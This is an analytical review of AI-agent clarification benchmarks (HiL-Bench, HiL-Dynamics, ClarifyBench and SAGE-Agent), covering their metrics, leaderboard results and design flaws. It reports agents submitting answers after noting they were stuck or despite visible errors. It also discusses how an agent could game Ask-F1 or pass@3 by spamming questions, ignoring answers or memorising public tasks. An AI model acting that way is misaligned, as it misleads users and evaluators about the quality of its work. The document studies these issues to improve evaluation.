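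However, pooling hides how the resolved blockers are distributed across tasks. Suppose two agents ask the same number of questions and each resolve half of all blockers. The first resolves every blocker in half the tasks and none in the rest, while the second resolves half the blockers in every task. Their pooled scores are identical, but only the first can be expected to complete any tasks. Pooling also applies the half-score rule across the whole benchmark, so whether a question about pit stops is worth asking depends partly on how the agent did on unrelated software tasks.

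### When Llama misjudges a question

All these calculations take Llama's judgements of relevance as correct. To check them, Elfeki and colleagues had two people label agents' questions as relevant or irrelevant to each blocker, and a third person settle disagreements. They report that Llama had 97% precision and 91% recall, meaning that people agreed with 97% of its acceptances and that it accepted 91% of the questions people considered relevant. It replied "irrelevant question" to the other 9%.

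To estimate the effect on a score, suppose an agent asks five questions about a task with five blockers, and four of the questions should be accepted. Its Ask-F1 should be 8/10, or 80%. If Llama accepts each good question with probability 0.91, the expected number of hits is 3.64 and the score falls to 72.8%. Mistaken acceptances offset some of this loss. If the 3.64 correct acceptances are 97% of the total, Llama accepts 3.75 questions and the score is 75%. With the numbers of questions and blockers fixed, Ask-F1 is proportional to hits, so the two kinds of error together multiply any score by about 0.94, which would lower a 50% score to about 47%.

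The errors matter more within a single task, because the agent needs every answer. If an agent asks one good question about each of four blockers, and Llama's errors are independent, the chance that Llama accepts all four the first time is 0.91⁴, or 69%. In the other 31% of such tasks, the agent has to rephrase at least one question to get every answer. If Llama rejects one question and the agent gives up on it, the agent's Ask-F1 is 75% and it will almost certainly fail the task. If it rephrases the question and Llama accepts it, its Ask-F1 is 89% and it can still finish.

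Elfeki and colleagues added trigger questions to any task where Llama accepted fewer than 80% of agents' good questions, until it accepted more than 85%. Even at 85%, the chance that Llama accepts four good questions in a row is only 52%. They aimed for higher precision than recall, arguing that rejecting valid questions undermines the benchmark while accepting bad ones only modestly inflates scores. That argument seems to favor prioritizing Llama's recall instead.

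Llama might recognise good questions more reliably in one model's style than in another's, and the validation figures would not show this because they are overall rates. Unlike an error that affected all agents equally, this could change the ranking. If two agents should both score 50%, but Llama accepted 95% of one's good questions and 87% of the other's, they would score 47.5% and 43.5%, not counting any bad questions it accepted. A difference of a few points between models is therefore weak evidence that one asks better questions.

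### Does the metric prevent gaming?

Elfeki and colleagues claim that the structure of Ask-F1 "architecturally prevents gaming through question spam". This is nearly right for crude spam, apart from the loophole for repeated questions. On a task with *k* blockers, an agent that asks *n* different questions can score at most 2*k*/(*n* + *k*), even if it resolves every blocker. With four blockers, the maximum is 50% for 12 questions and 15% for 50.

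This is less true of an agent that simply can't tell which questions matter. Suppose an agent lists 20 things that might be unclear in a task, and four are real blockers, but it doesn't know which four. If it asks about five at random, it can expect to resolve one blocker and score 22%. If it asks about ten, it can expect to resolve two and score 29%. If it asks about all 20, it resolves all four and scores 33%. Lipton and colleagues prove the general result that a system that can't tell positives from negatives maximises expected F1 by calling everything positive. They consider this undesirable when true positives are rare.

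A score of 33% is poor, but an agent that asks too little can score even lower. GPT-5.3-Codex had a combined Ask-F1 of 28%, with 56% precision and 18% recall. Ask-F1 penalises the 16 useless questions, so an agent with good judgement would score higher, but an agent that can't tell which doubts matter still does best by asking all 20.

HiL-Bench also has no clear tasks as controls, and adding them would not work if the scorer averaged over tasks. On a clear task, *k* = 0, so the short form gives zero whether the agent asks one needless question or fifty, and is undefined if it asks none. *MOSS* has a similar problem, because queries with nothing to flag score zero even when the system rightly raises few alerts.

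Pooling would account for clear control tasks without any change to the formula, so the problem is more the lack of these tasks than the metric. Claude Opus 4.6's combined precision of 40% and recall of 49% imply about 554 hits from 1,385 questions, for an Ask-F1 of 44%. With 300 additional clear tasks, its score would fall to 39% if it asked one needless question in each and stay at 44% if it asked none.

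Ask-F1 doesn't measure timing either. An agent that writes the whole query and then asks what "quick" means gets the same credit as one that asks before starting. The metric also doesn't measure whether the agent uses the answers, so an agent could ask four perfect questions, ignore every reply, submit its original guess and score 100%.

Pass@3 detects an agent that ignores the answers it receives, which is a good reason to report it alongside Ask-F1. The two measures can also disagree when the agent uses every answer properly. On a task with four blockers, an agent that asks three good questions and misses the last blocker gets an Ask-F1 of 86% but fails the task. An agent that needs 12 questions to resolve all four gets 50% and can succeed. Which agent is better depends on whether the person would rather answer nine more questions or receive a wrong result, but Ask-F1 ranks the failing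 agent higher regardless.

On the leaderboard page, Elfeki and colleagues compare GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both solved about 20% of tasks on pass@3 despite Ask-F1 scores of 30% and 43%. They say that Gemini asks more questions and resolves more blockers, while GLM asks fewer but is more efficient at turning answers into finished work. But GLM resolved 42% of an average of 3.77 blockers with 23% precision, which implies about 6.9 questions per task, compared with 4.6 for Gemini, so GLM asked more questions, not fewer. GLM may well have made better use of the answers, since it solved about as many tasks while resolving slightly fewer blockers per task, 1.6 against 1.8. But it could also have resolved all the blockers in some tasks and very few in others, and the pooled scores fit either explanation.

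## What HiL-Bench found, from April to December 2026

In April 2026, Scale AI tested four models on HiL-Bench: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex. All four ran in the SWE-agent harness with the same tools and step limit. Each attempted the tasks under three conditions: with full information, with the blockers but without ask_human(), and with both the blockers and ask_human().

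Models that couldn't ask questions solved almost nothing, as the necessity check is meant to ensure. The useful comparison is between the pass rates with full information and with ask_human(). Elfeki and colleagues call the difference the "judgment gap". Both pass rates in the table are pass@3.

| Domain and model | Solved with full information | Solved with ask_human() | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
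|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL: Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 4.5 | 54% | 61% | 57% |
| SQL: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 6.6 | 36% | 59% | 44% |
| SQL: GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 1.7 | 54% | 23% | 32% |
| SQL: GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 1.0 | 55% | 14% | 22% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 4.7 | 26% | 35% | 30% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 5% | 2.7 | 48% | 36% | 41% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 64% | 1% | 1.8 | 52% | 27% | 36% |
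| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 2% | 1.5 | 57% | 24% | 33% |

The smallest gap, Claude's on SQL, is 52 percentage points. The two GPT models hardly used the tool. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per SQL task, so even perfect questions could have resolved only about a quarter of the blockers. Claude asked far more, but in some failed runs it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

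The published figures differ slightly. The paper's text and the announcement by Elfeki and colleagues give the best pass@3 scores as 38% on SQL and 12% on software. The paper's results table has 39.3% and 9.4%, which the leaderboard page rounds to 39% and 9%. Another version of the paper has 38% and 12% in its table too, so the two pairs probably come from different rounds of scoring. On 150 software tasks, the difference between 12% and 9.4% is about four tasks, too few to affect any conclusion.

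### Why software blockers were harder to find

Claude and Gemini each resolved about 60% of the blockers in SQL tasks but only about 35% in software tasks. Elfeki and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' training. Frontier models are trained on so much code that they fill in a missing software requirement from common practice, without detecting that it is missing. A SQL task depends on one organisation's definitions, such as what makes a school "overcrowded", and general training provides no obvious answer.

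The layout of the tasks may also matter. In a SQL task, an agent can search the business information for "quick pit stops" and easily notice when nothing comes back. A code repository has no equivalent place to look, and it nearly always contains some similar function that suggests an answer. Software tasks also have more contradictions, which an agent can spot only by comparing two statements that each look fine.

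Elfeki and colleagues' explanation fits Gemini, which asked 6.6 questions per SQL task and only 2.7 per software task. It fits Claude less well, because Claude asked slightly more questions on software than on SQL. The ask_human() tool accepted only 26% of its software questions as relevant, compared with 54% on SQL. Claude was clearly looking for missing information, but its questions were either about the wrong things or too broad for the tool to accept.

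The GPT models don't show the pattern, as both had higher recall on software than on SQL (27% against 23% for GPT-5.4, and 24% against 14% for GPT-5.3-Codex). The leaderboard page's remark that SQL scores are "consistently higher" across all models is true of the four pass rates in April, but not of recall or Ask-F1. A full explanation would therefore have to involve the models as well as the tasks, and no experiment has yet separated their effects.

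### From recall to success

An agent normally has to resolve every blocker in a task to solve it, so a respectable recall can still produce a poor pass rate. A simple calculation illustrates this. Suppose an agent resolves each blocker with probability *r*, independently of the others, and always writes a correct solution once it has all the answers. On a task with *k* blockers, it succeeds in one run with probability *r^k*, and in at least one of three independent runs with probability

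1 − (1 − *r^k*)³.

Claude Opus 4.6 had 61% recall on SQL. On a task with four blockers, it would resolve all of them in about 14% of runs (0.61⁴), which gives a pass@3 of about 36%. Its actual pass@3 was 39%. The next table repeats the calculation for the SQL tasks, with three models that Scale had added by late May.

| Model | Recall on SQL | Calculated pass@3 | Actual pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
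| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63% | 40% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 36% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 32% | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 20% | 27% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43% | 10% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 0.8% | 17% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 0.1% | 5% |

The calculation works for the models with high recall but fails badly for the rest. GPT-5.4 solved about 20 times as many tasks as the calculation predicts, so the blockers it resolved must cluster in certain tasks. For example, if it resolved every blocker in 17% of tasks and 7% of the blockers in the others, its overall recall would be 23% and it would solve about 17% of tasks. Lucky guesses may also have helped, since an agent can ask about two blockers and guess the other two, but the necessity check should limit how often that works.

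Clustering probably affects Claude and Gemini too. They failed about a tenth of the SQL tasks even with full information, so without clustering their real scores should be a little below the calculated ones, but both are slightly above.

Because the chances multiply, a moderate rise in recall can cause a very large rise in the pass rate. For example, from GPT-5.4 to OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, recall on software tasks doubled from 27% to 55%, and pass@3 rose from 1% to 32%. With the software average of 3.55 blockers per task, the formula gives pass@3 rates of 3% and 32%. Precision fell from 52% to 43%, and Ask-F1 rose by only 12 points, compared with 31 points for pass@3.

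GPT-5.5's results also made several of the April conclusions outdated within weeks. The paper's text has no model above 50% recall on software tasks, but GPT-5.5 reached 55%. Its combined Ask-F1 was 53%, while the leaderboard page gives 44% as the highest. It was also the first of these models to solve more software tasks than SQL tasks.

Models with the same recall can solve different shares of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 both had 35% recall on software, but Opus 4.7 solved 15% of the tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 9%, even though Opus 4.7's combined Ask-F1 was two points lower. Either Opus 4.7 made better use of the answers it got, or the blockers it resolved were more concentrated in certain tasks.

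### The same model in a different harness

Most people don't use these models through SWE-agent. In HiL-Dynamics, published in May, Trinh and colleagues tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, Codex with GPT-5.5, Google's Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenCode with GLM-5.1. Claude Code, Codex and Antigravity have their own tools for questioning the user but seldom used them. OpenCode has none, so the researchers gave it a copy of ask_human(), which it also seldom used.

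With default settings, Codex had a pass@3 of 7% and Claude Code 3%. The models they ran had solved 29% and 27% in SWE-agent, a research harness whose prompt plainly tells the model that a knowledgeable person is available. So each model did far worse in its own developer's harness. The HiL-Dynamics fractions could cover either the whole benchmark or one domain of 150 tasks, but each model's SWE-agent score was also higher in every individual domain.

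Trinh and colleagues then tried to get the agents to ask more. They wrote a skill file with instructions on when to ask and how to phrase a question, and reinforced it in the system prompt. They also gave the custom tool to the three agents that already had a built-in one, which they used much less effectively. Every agent improved, but by very different amounts. Codex rose from 7% to 53%, and Claude Code from 3% to 15%.

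Codex and Claude Code responded to different instructions. Codex improved greatly when it was warned that it must ask or fail and given a stricter rule about when it could skip a question. The same combination took Claude Code only to 12%. Claude Code responded more to the stricter rule. The original instructions let an agent skip a question if it believed the codebase contained the answer, while the revised version required it to ask even if the code implied the answer. Trinh and colleagues report a 22% improvement from this change. This is probably a relative increase, like their 630% figure for Codex, and a rise from 12% to 14.7% would fit. Codex gained nothing from the stricter rule by itself because it was already asking about as often as it was going to.

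Both instructions suit HiL-Bench unusually well because every task has blockers whose answers are never in the codebase. In ordinary work, the code often contains the answer, so the same instructions could lead an agent to ask many needless questions.

The harness also affected how GPT-5.5 worked. It tended to ask questions early in SWE-agent but explored the code first in Codex. It also checked its work much less in SWE-agent, while in Codex it often submitted work despite visible errors. A HiL-Bench score therefore describes a model in a particular harness with particular instructions, and could be very different with another setup. Even the best setups remained well short of the full-information results.

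### The leaderboard in December

By 5 December 2026, the leaderboard had 41 entries, and 22 of them were above 50%. The table shows a selection.

| Rank | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Muse Wonder 1.0 | Meta | 79.67 |
| 2 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 77.33 |
| 3 | Grok 4.7 | xAI | 76.00 |
| 4 | Muse Ember 1.0 | Meta | 74.00 |
| 5 | GPT 6.1 Terra | OpenAI | 68.00 |
| 7 | MiniMax M3.1 Flash | MiniMax | 65.67 |
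| 8 | GPT 6 Astra | OpenAI | 65.32 |
| 10 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 62.00 |
| 18 | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 57.00 |
| 30 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 38.33 |

The top of the list changes quickly. In an earlier snapshot of Scale Labs' leaderboard overview, Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT 6 Astra followed Muse Wonder 1.0, but they are now sixth and eighth.

The page defines both pass@3 and Ask-F1 but does not label the score it ranks by, which appears to be pass@3. Muse Wonder's 79.67% is 239 tasks out of 300, and Claude Fable 5.2's 77.33% is 232 out of 300. Nearly all the other scores also match whole numbers of tasks out of 300, apart from a few that fit totals of 297 to 299. The score for SWE-2, which ran in its own harness, Devin, fits 123 out of 200, the size of the public set. Ask-F1 scores would not be expected to fall on these fractions. The published margins of error also match the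 Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion of successes. GPT-5.4 is listed at 9.67, close to its earlier pass@3 of 9% and far from its Ask-F1 of 34%.

With 300 tasks, the margin of error is four to six points for most models, so the order of the top few is uncertain. Muse Wonder leads Claude Fable 5.2 by seven tasks and Grok 4.7 by 11. Scale ran some models at medium reasoning effort and others at high or maximum. Claude Fable 5.2 ran at medium, so it may score higher at a higher setting.

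Newer and larger models do not always score higher. Claude Opus 4.8 scores six points below Opus 4.7, and GPT 5.6 Sol scores seven below GPT 5.5, although either drop could be due to chance. DeepSeek V4 Flash scores 47.81 and V4 Pro scores 38.46, even though developers normally use "Flash" for the smaller, faster version of a model.

### Older models with new scores

Several models from the spring now have much higher scores than they did then.

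| Model | Recall, spring | Pass@3, spring | Score, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 29% | 39.67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | 27% | 41.67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 24% | 38.33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 20% | 35.33% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29% | 15% | 18.67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 9% | 9.67% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 18% | 4% | 4.33% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 12% | 7% | 6.33% |

The number of tasks Claude Opus 4.6 solved rose from about 72 to 115, too large a change to be due to chance. The leaderboard page doesn't explain the increase. Its commentary still describes the April results and names Opus 4.6 as the best model with 24%, while the ranking below it lists Opus 4.6 in 30th place with 38.33%.

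The four models that resolved about half the blockers gained between 11 and 15 points, while the three with the lowest recall barely moved. If Scale had started marking solutions more leniently, GPT-5.4 should probably have gained something as well. A change to ask_human() would fit these results better, because it would mainly help agents that ask a lot of questions. The tool originally rejected about 9% of good questions. If it now accepted all of them, recall would rise by about a tenth, and under the independence formula Claude Opus 4.6 would go from 24% to about 33%, which would account for most of its increase. A higher step limit or repairs to faulty tasks could also have contributed.

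Whatever the cause, the December scores are not comparable with the April ones. Claude Fable 5.2 solves about twice as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 on the current list, which is the fairer comparison. Measured against Opus 4.6's April score of 24%, Fable 5.2 would appear more than three times as good.

### How much of the gap is left

The April paper's finding of a universal gap, with no frontier model recovering more than a fraction of its full-information performance, is out of date. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 24% of tasks with ask_human() and 80% with full information, so it recovered 30%. The leaderboard has no full-information scores for the newest models. But because no model can solve more than 100% of the tasks, Muse Wonder must recover at least 80% of its full-information performance, and its gap can be at most about 20 points.

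For many other models the gap is probably still large. Claude Opus 5 scores 57% on HiL-Bench, while Scale Labs lists it at 99.4% on the full version of SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of fully specified software tasks. The comparison is loose, because half of HiL-Bench is SQL and the 99.4% was measured with Claude Code instead of SWE-agent. But with scores this far apart, the model is presumably still failing many HiL-Bench tasks because of blockers it never resolved.

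The leaderboard also has no Ask-F1 scores for the newest models, so it's unclear how they improved. They may have become better at noticing gaps. Developers could have trained for this directly, since training raised a smaller model's Ask-F1 in Scale's April experiment. Recall would have to improve less than the pass rates suggest. With 3.77 blockers per task, the independence formula gives Claude Opus 4.6's current score at a recall of about 60% and Muse Wonder's at about 79%.

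The models may also simply be asking more questions. Ranking by pass@3 doesn't penalize useless questions, so an agent that asked 20 questions about every task to resolve four blockers could top this leaderboard despite an Ask-F1 of 33%. Scale must already have the data to rule this out, because the ask_human() calls from the runs that produced the pass rates would also give precision and recall.

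Another possibility is that models have become better at guessing. The necessity check covered the reference models of early 2026, and a stronger model might infer some answers that those models could not. This is harder to assess because 200 of the 300 HiL-Bench tasks have been public since the spring. Scale Labs lists a model only the first time its developer encounters the prompts, but that rule does little for tasks that are already public. A model that had memorised all 200 and solved 35 of the 100 private tasks would score 78%, enough for second place. There is no evidence that any model has done this, and separate scores for the public and private tasks would settle the question.

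Those separate scores would be especially welcome because Meta's Muse models rank first and fourth on a leaderboard run by Scale, and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, came from Scale (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). This connection doesn't suggest that the scores are wrong, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 are within a few points of them. Outside researchers could check the result by running Muse Wonder on the 200 public tasks, with and without ask_human(), and counting its questions.

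## How ClarifyBench tests clarification through tool calls

ClarifyBench includes complete requests, which HiL-Bench lacks, and reports how many questions each agent asked, which HiL-Bench's leaderboard does not. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) introduces the benchmark for agents that choose a tool and fill in its arguments, such as the date and seat class of a flight booking. An agent does well if its tool calls match a set of reference calls.

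ClarifyBench has 92 tools in five simulated domains: PDF documents, vehicle control, stock trading, travel and a file system. The tasks are much smaller than HiL-Bench's and need 3.8 tool calls on average. Each task opens with one of three kinds of request. An explicit request contains everything the agent needs. An ambiguous request omits at least one tool argument or states it vaguely. An infeasible request would cause an error if the agent carried it out literally, such as a request to put 60 gallons of fuel into a tank that holds 50.

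### Turning a working call into a vague request

For the document tasks, Suri and colleagues started from tool calls that had run successfully in DocPilot, an assistant for editing PDFs, so they already knew the right answers. They hid up to three randomly chosen arguments from each call and had GPT-4o write five versions of the user's request without the hidden details. A person then chose the best version. For example, if the original call put a signature at the top left of page 1 and overwrote the old file, hiding the position might change the request to "Sign the first page and save over the original."

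HiL-Bench also removes details from complete tasks, but it then checks that agents rarely succeed without asking. Suri and colleagues describe no such check for ClarifyBench, and many of its tool-call arguments have only a few possible values. Whether to overwrite a file is a yes-or-no choice, and a flight has three seat classes. An agent that never asks can guess many of these correctly and get full marks.

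The other four domains come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, an older tool-calling benchmark that already had explicit and ambiguous requests. Suri and colleagues added infeasible requests by writing rules that corrupt valid calls, producing page numbers beyond the end of the document, flights from an airport to itself, file names with forbidden characters and share orders larger than the account balance. The agent should notice the problem and presumably ask for a value that works, since the scoring still compares the agent's calls with reference calls.

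The preprint's summary table does not add up. It gives a total of 716 tasks, but the three kinds of request sum to 652.

| Domain | Tools | Stated total | Explicit | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 18 | 181 | 49 | 49 | 48 | 35 |
| Vehicle control | 22 | 139 | 50 | 39 | 49 | 1 |
| Stocks | 19 | 143 | 49 | 46 | 38 | 10 |
| Travel | 15 | 119 | 50 | 40 | 18 | 11 |
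| Files | 18 | 134 | 43 | 39 | 45 | 7 |
| All | 92 | 716 | 241 | 213 | 198 | 64 |

More than half of the 64 unexplained tasks are in the document domain. The totals may date from before a final round of filtering, but the preprint doesn't explain the difference. Because the preprint reports results only for the three kinds of request, 652 is the safer figure for the size of the test. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026) published a revised version under the same title in the *Findings of ACL* in July. Its abstract repeats the main percentages but gives no task count.

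### A simulated user with a hidden intent

The simulated user is a language model that is given the person's intent and the correct arguments for the current request. It is instructed to answer only the specific question, briefly, and to reveal nothing about later requests. When the agent finishes, the simulated user decides whether the person would want anything else and, if so, writes the next request. Tasks have 2.4 follow-up requests on average.

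ClarifyBench's simulated user is less constrained than HiL-Bench's ask_human(), which returns a fixed answer to one blocker at a time. The simulated user replies in its own words and has no "irrelevant question" response. Its instructions also don't limit it to one gap per reply, so an agent could ask for the page and position of a signature in one message and get both. This is closer to how people talk, but two agents that ask the same thing may get different replies, and even different follow-up requests, which adds noise to comparisons between them.

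### Four measures

Suri and colleagues report four numbers:

- Coverage is the share of tool calls that match the reference, including their arguments.
- Tool match is the rate at which the agent chose the right tools.
- Parameter match is the rate at which it filled in the right arguments.
- The average number of questions is counted per task, so it includes questions about the follow-up requests.

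Suppose the reference calls convert a file to Word format and then add a signature. The conversion needs two arguments and the signature needs three. An agent makes both calls but puts the signature at the top middle instead of the top left. Its tool match is 100%, its parameter match is 4 out of 5 (80%), and its coverage is 1 out of 2 (50%).

ClarifyBench doesn't use Ask-F1, and couldn't without more labels, because it counts questions without recording whether they were useful. Asking where the signature should go counts the same as asking for a page number that the person has already given. A low count is good only if coverage stays high. Even together, the two measures can't distinguish an agent that asked one good question from one that asked a useless question and guessed well.

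### How SAGE-Agent decides whether to ask

Suri and colleagues built ClarifyBench alongside SAGE-Agent, a method that calculates whether a question is worth asking. The method first has a language model propose several candidate tool calls, leaving an argument blank where the request doesn't determine its value.

SAGE-Agent then gives each candidate a weight by multiplying one factor per argument. A filled-in argument has a factor of 1. A blank with a finite number of possible values has a factor of 1 divided by that number, and a blank that could be anything has a factor of 0.0001. For example, a flight booking whose only blanks are the seat class (three options) and the payment card (two cards on file) gets a weight of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. SAGE-Agent divides each weight by the total to get probabilities.

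These probabilities are rather crude. Three candidates that each have one blank, with 6, 10 and 15 possible values, would get probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, even though the number of options doesn't affect which call the person wants. The factor of 1 is a bigger problem. If the language model fills in "economy" because most people fly economy, SAGE-Agent treats the seat class as certain and has no reason to ask about it. Suri and colleagues warn that models often invent missing arguments. The 2026 abstract says the method cleanly separates what the user wants from what the model predicts, but that holds only if the model leaves the right arguments blank.

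Next, the language model writes five possible questions and lists the arguments that each one is about. SAGE-Agent scores them by their expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which here means the expected rise in the probability of making the right call. It sorts the candidates into groups that would lead to the same answer and calculates

EVPI = (the highest probability in each group, added up) − (the highest probability overall).

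Suppose there are three candidate positions for the signature: top left with probability 0.5, top middle with 0.3 and top right with 0.2. If the agent acts now, it should choose top left, which is right half the time. It could instead ask, "Do you want it on the left?" A "yes" makes it certain, and after a "no" it chooses top middle, which is then right 60% of the time. Asking raises its overall chance of being right from 50% to 80%, so the question's EVPI is (0.5 + 0.3) − 0.5 = 0.3.

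The question "Left, middle or right?" separates all three, so the agent will always choose correctly once it has the answer. The question's EVPI is therefore (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) − 0.5 = 0.5, which makes it the better one.

### The charge for asking again

SAGE-Agent subtracts a penalty for repetition from a question's score. For each argument the question is about, the penalty is λ times the number of earlier questions about that argument. Suri and colleagues set λ to 0.5 in their main experiments. The agent stops asking when the best remaining score is less than α (set to 0.1) times the probability of the leading candidate, when it reaches a set level of confidence, or when it runs out of questions. It then makes the most probable call.

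In the signature example, the agent asks a question only if the question scores at least 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the agent has not yet asked about the position, "Left, middle or right?" scores 0.5, so it asks. If it has already asked where the signature should go and the person replied "somewhere at the top", the same question gets a penalty of 0.5 and scores zero. The agent then puts the signature at the top left, with a 50% chance of being wrong, although one more question would have settled the position.

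The formulas give a general threshold for each case. A question that separates all the candidates has an EVPI of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the leading one. If the question is new, the agent asks it when 1 − *p* is at least 0.1*p*, which means when *p* is below about 91%. If the agent has already asked once about the same argument, it asks again only when *p* is below about 45%. (The paper's appendix describes α the other way round, with small values making the agent stop early. Under the formula, it is larger values that do this.)

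The score does not depend on how much harm a mistake would do, so deleting the wrong page counts the same as highlighting the wrong word. It also does not penalize the first question about any argument, however busy the user is.

After the user answers, SAGE-Agent removes the values that the answer rules out and recalculates the probabilities. For example, if the user says "not business class", two of the three seat classes remain. If a call fails, the agent first tries to repair it and may ask a question about the error, which probably helps with infeasible requests.

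Suri and colleagues tested the penalty for repeated questions with GPT-4o on 70 tasks of each kind. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 cut the number of questions by 18% on ambiguous requests, 27% on explicit ones and 24% on infeasible ones, while the other measures changed by less than 3%. They conclude that the eliminated questions were redundant. That seems right for this benchmark, where the simulated user has the correct arguments and gives relevant answers. Real people, as in Zhou's planning tasks, often leave out a fact the agent needs, and it may then be right to ask about the same thing again.

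### Results with GPT-4o and Qwen

Suri and colleagues compared SAGE-Agent with four other methods, all built on ReAct, a standard loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. Plain ReAct adds only a tool for asking questions. ProCOT adds a step in which the model looks for ambiguities before it acts. Active Task Disambiguation generates several possible solutions and picks the question that best distinguishes them. Domain-aware ReAct puts the tools' argument definitions into the prompt. The table shows coverage, with the average number of questions per task in brackets.

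| Model and method | Ambiguous | Explicit | Infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: plain ReAct | 42.9% (2.68) | 61.2% (2.15) | 58.9% (2.21) |
| GPT-4o: ProCOT | 54.3% (2.07) | 67.0% (2.14) | 61.5% (2.43) |
| GPT-4o: Active Task Disambiguation | 45.6% (3.42) | 67.0% (2.94) | 65.3% (2.63) |
| GPT-4o: Domain-aware ReAct | 55.7% (2.56) | 68.1% (2.10) | 61.5% (2.03) |
| GPT-4o: SAGE-Agent | 59.7% (1.39) | 71.7% (1.08) | 67.3% (1.26) |
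| Qwen2.5-14B: plain ReAct | 40.3% (1.78) | 51.9% (1.69) | 42.4% (1.82) |
| Qwen2.5-14B: ProCOT | 52.5% (1.89) | 61.8% (1.69) | 52.1% (1.78) |
| Qwen2.5-14B: Active Task Disambiguation | 43.0% (2.45) | 59.8% (2.31) | 52.2% (2.22) |
| Qwen2.5-14B: Domain-aware ReAct | 51.1% (2.07) | 60.9% (1.61) | 55.8% (1.66) |
| Qwen2.5-14B: SAGE-Agent | 54.6% (1.41) | 64.6% (0.93) | 61.8% (1.49) |

SAGE-Agent has the highest coverage and asks the fewest questions in all six comparisons. The abstracts of both versions of the paper summarise this as 7–39% higher coverage on ambiguous tasks with 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions. The coverage gains are relative. With GPT-4o, SAGE-Agent's coverage (59.7%) is 7% higher than the best alternative's (55.7%) and 39% higher than plain ReAct's (42.9%). In percentage points, the gains are 4 and 17 with GPT-4o, and 2 and 14 with Qwen.

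The range for questions combines explicit and ambiguous requests. The 2.7 ratio comes from explicit requests, where Active Task Disambiguation asked 2.94 questions and SAGE-Agent asked 1.08. On ambiguous requests, the ratio ranges from 1.5 to 2.5 with GPT-4o and from 1.3 to 1.7 with Qwen.

SAGE-Agent needs somewhat more computation than the simpler methods. With GPT-4o it used about 22,000 input tokens, compared with 14,000 to 18,000 for plain ReAct, ProCOT and Domain-aware ReAct. The extra computation is worthwhile if it saves the user even a little time.

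It is less clear that the higher coverage comes from better questions. With GPT-4o, SAGE-Agent leads Domain-aware ReAct by 4.0 points on ambiguous requests and by 3.6 on explicit requests, where nothing should be missing. With Qwen, the leads are 3.5 and 3.7. Because the advantage is about as large when there should be nothing to clarify, it may come from weighing several candidate calls or from repairing failed ones. But SAGE-Agent's lead over plain ReAct with GPT-4o grows from 10.5 points on explicit requests to 16.9 on ambiguous ones, so handling of missing information probably accounts for some of that lead.

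The explicit results also show that many failures are unrelated to clarification. Even when given all the information it needed, SAGE-Agent with GPT-4o covered only 72% of the calls. It chose the right tool 94% of the time but got about a quarter of the arguments wrong.

### Questions about complete requests

The explicit requests serve as a control because they are clear, and Suri and colleagues consider zero questions ideal for them. Plain ReAct with GPT-4o asked 2.15 questions per task on these requests, while SAGE-Agent asked 1.08.

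Asking fewer questions doesn't show that an agent recognises complete requests, though. An agent that did would ask far more on ambiguous tasks than on explicit ones. With GPT-4o, plain ReAct asked 25% more questions on ambiguous tasks and SAGE-Agent asked 29% more. SAGE-Agent cut questions by about half on both kinds of task, but was hardly better at telling them apart. ProCOT asked slightly more on the explicit requests. SAGE-Agent did better with Qwen, asking 52% more on ambiguous tasks, compared with 5% more for plain ReAct.

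The ideal number of questions may also be slightly above zero, because a language model writes the follow-up requests during the conversation and may leave out a detail even when the opening request was complete. With three or four requests per conversation, 1.08 questions per task is roughly one for every three requests. The benchmark would be more informative if it separately reported questions about the opening request and the share of explicit tasks in which the agent asked nothing.

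### How firm the numbers are

Each average in the results has a wide ± figure, such as 59.73 ± 22.1 for SAGE-Agent's coverage on ambiguous requests with GPT-4o. The paper doesn't define the ± figure. It can't be a standard deviation across tasks in every case, though that is the obvious reading. SAGE-Agent's tool match on explicit requests is 93.65 ± 29.7, and numbers between 0 and 100 that average 93.65 can't have a standard deviation above about 24.4.

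If the coverage figures are nevertheless standard deviations over the 213 ambiguous tasks, the 4-point lead over Domain-aware ReAct has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, and the 2-point lead over ProCOT with Qwen has a margin of about 6, so either lead could be zero. These estimates treat the runs as independent, and a task-by-task comparison might give smaller margins. SAGE-Agent's 17-point lead over plain ReAct and its reduction of more than one question per task with GPT-4o are well outside the margin of error.

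The quality of the requests depends on very few people. According to the main text, one annotator checked GPT-4o's versions and chose one per task, while the appendix mentions two graduate students. Neither gives a measure of agreement between annotators. Careful checking matters most for the ambiguous requests, because a careless choice could leave in a clue to the hidden argument, and the agent would then be right not to ask.

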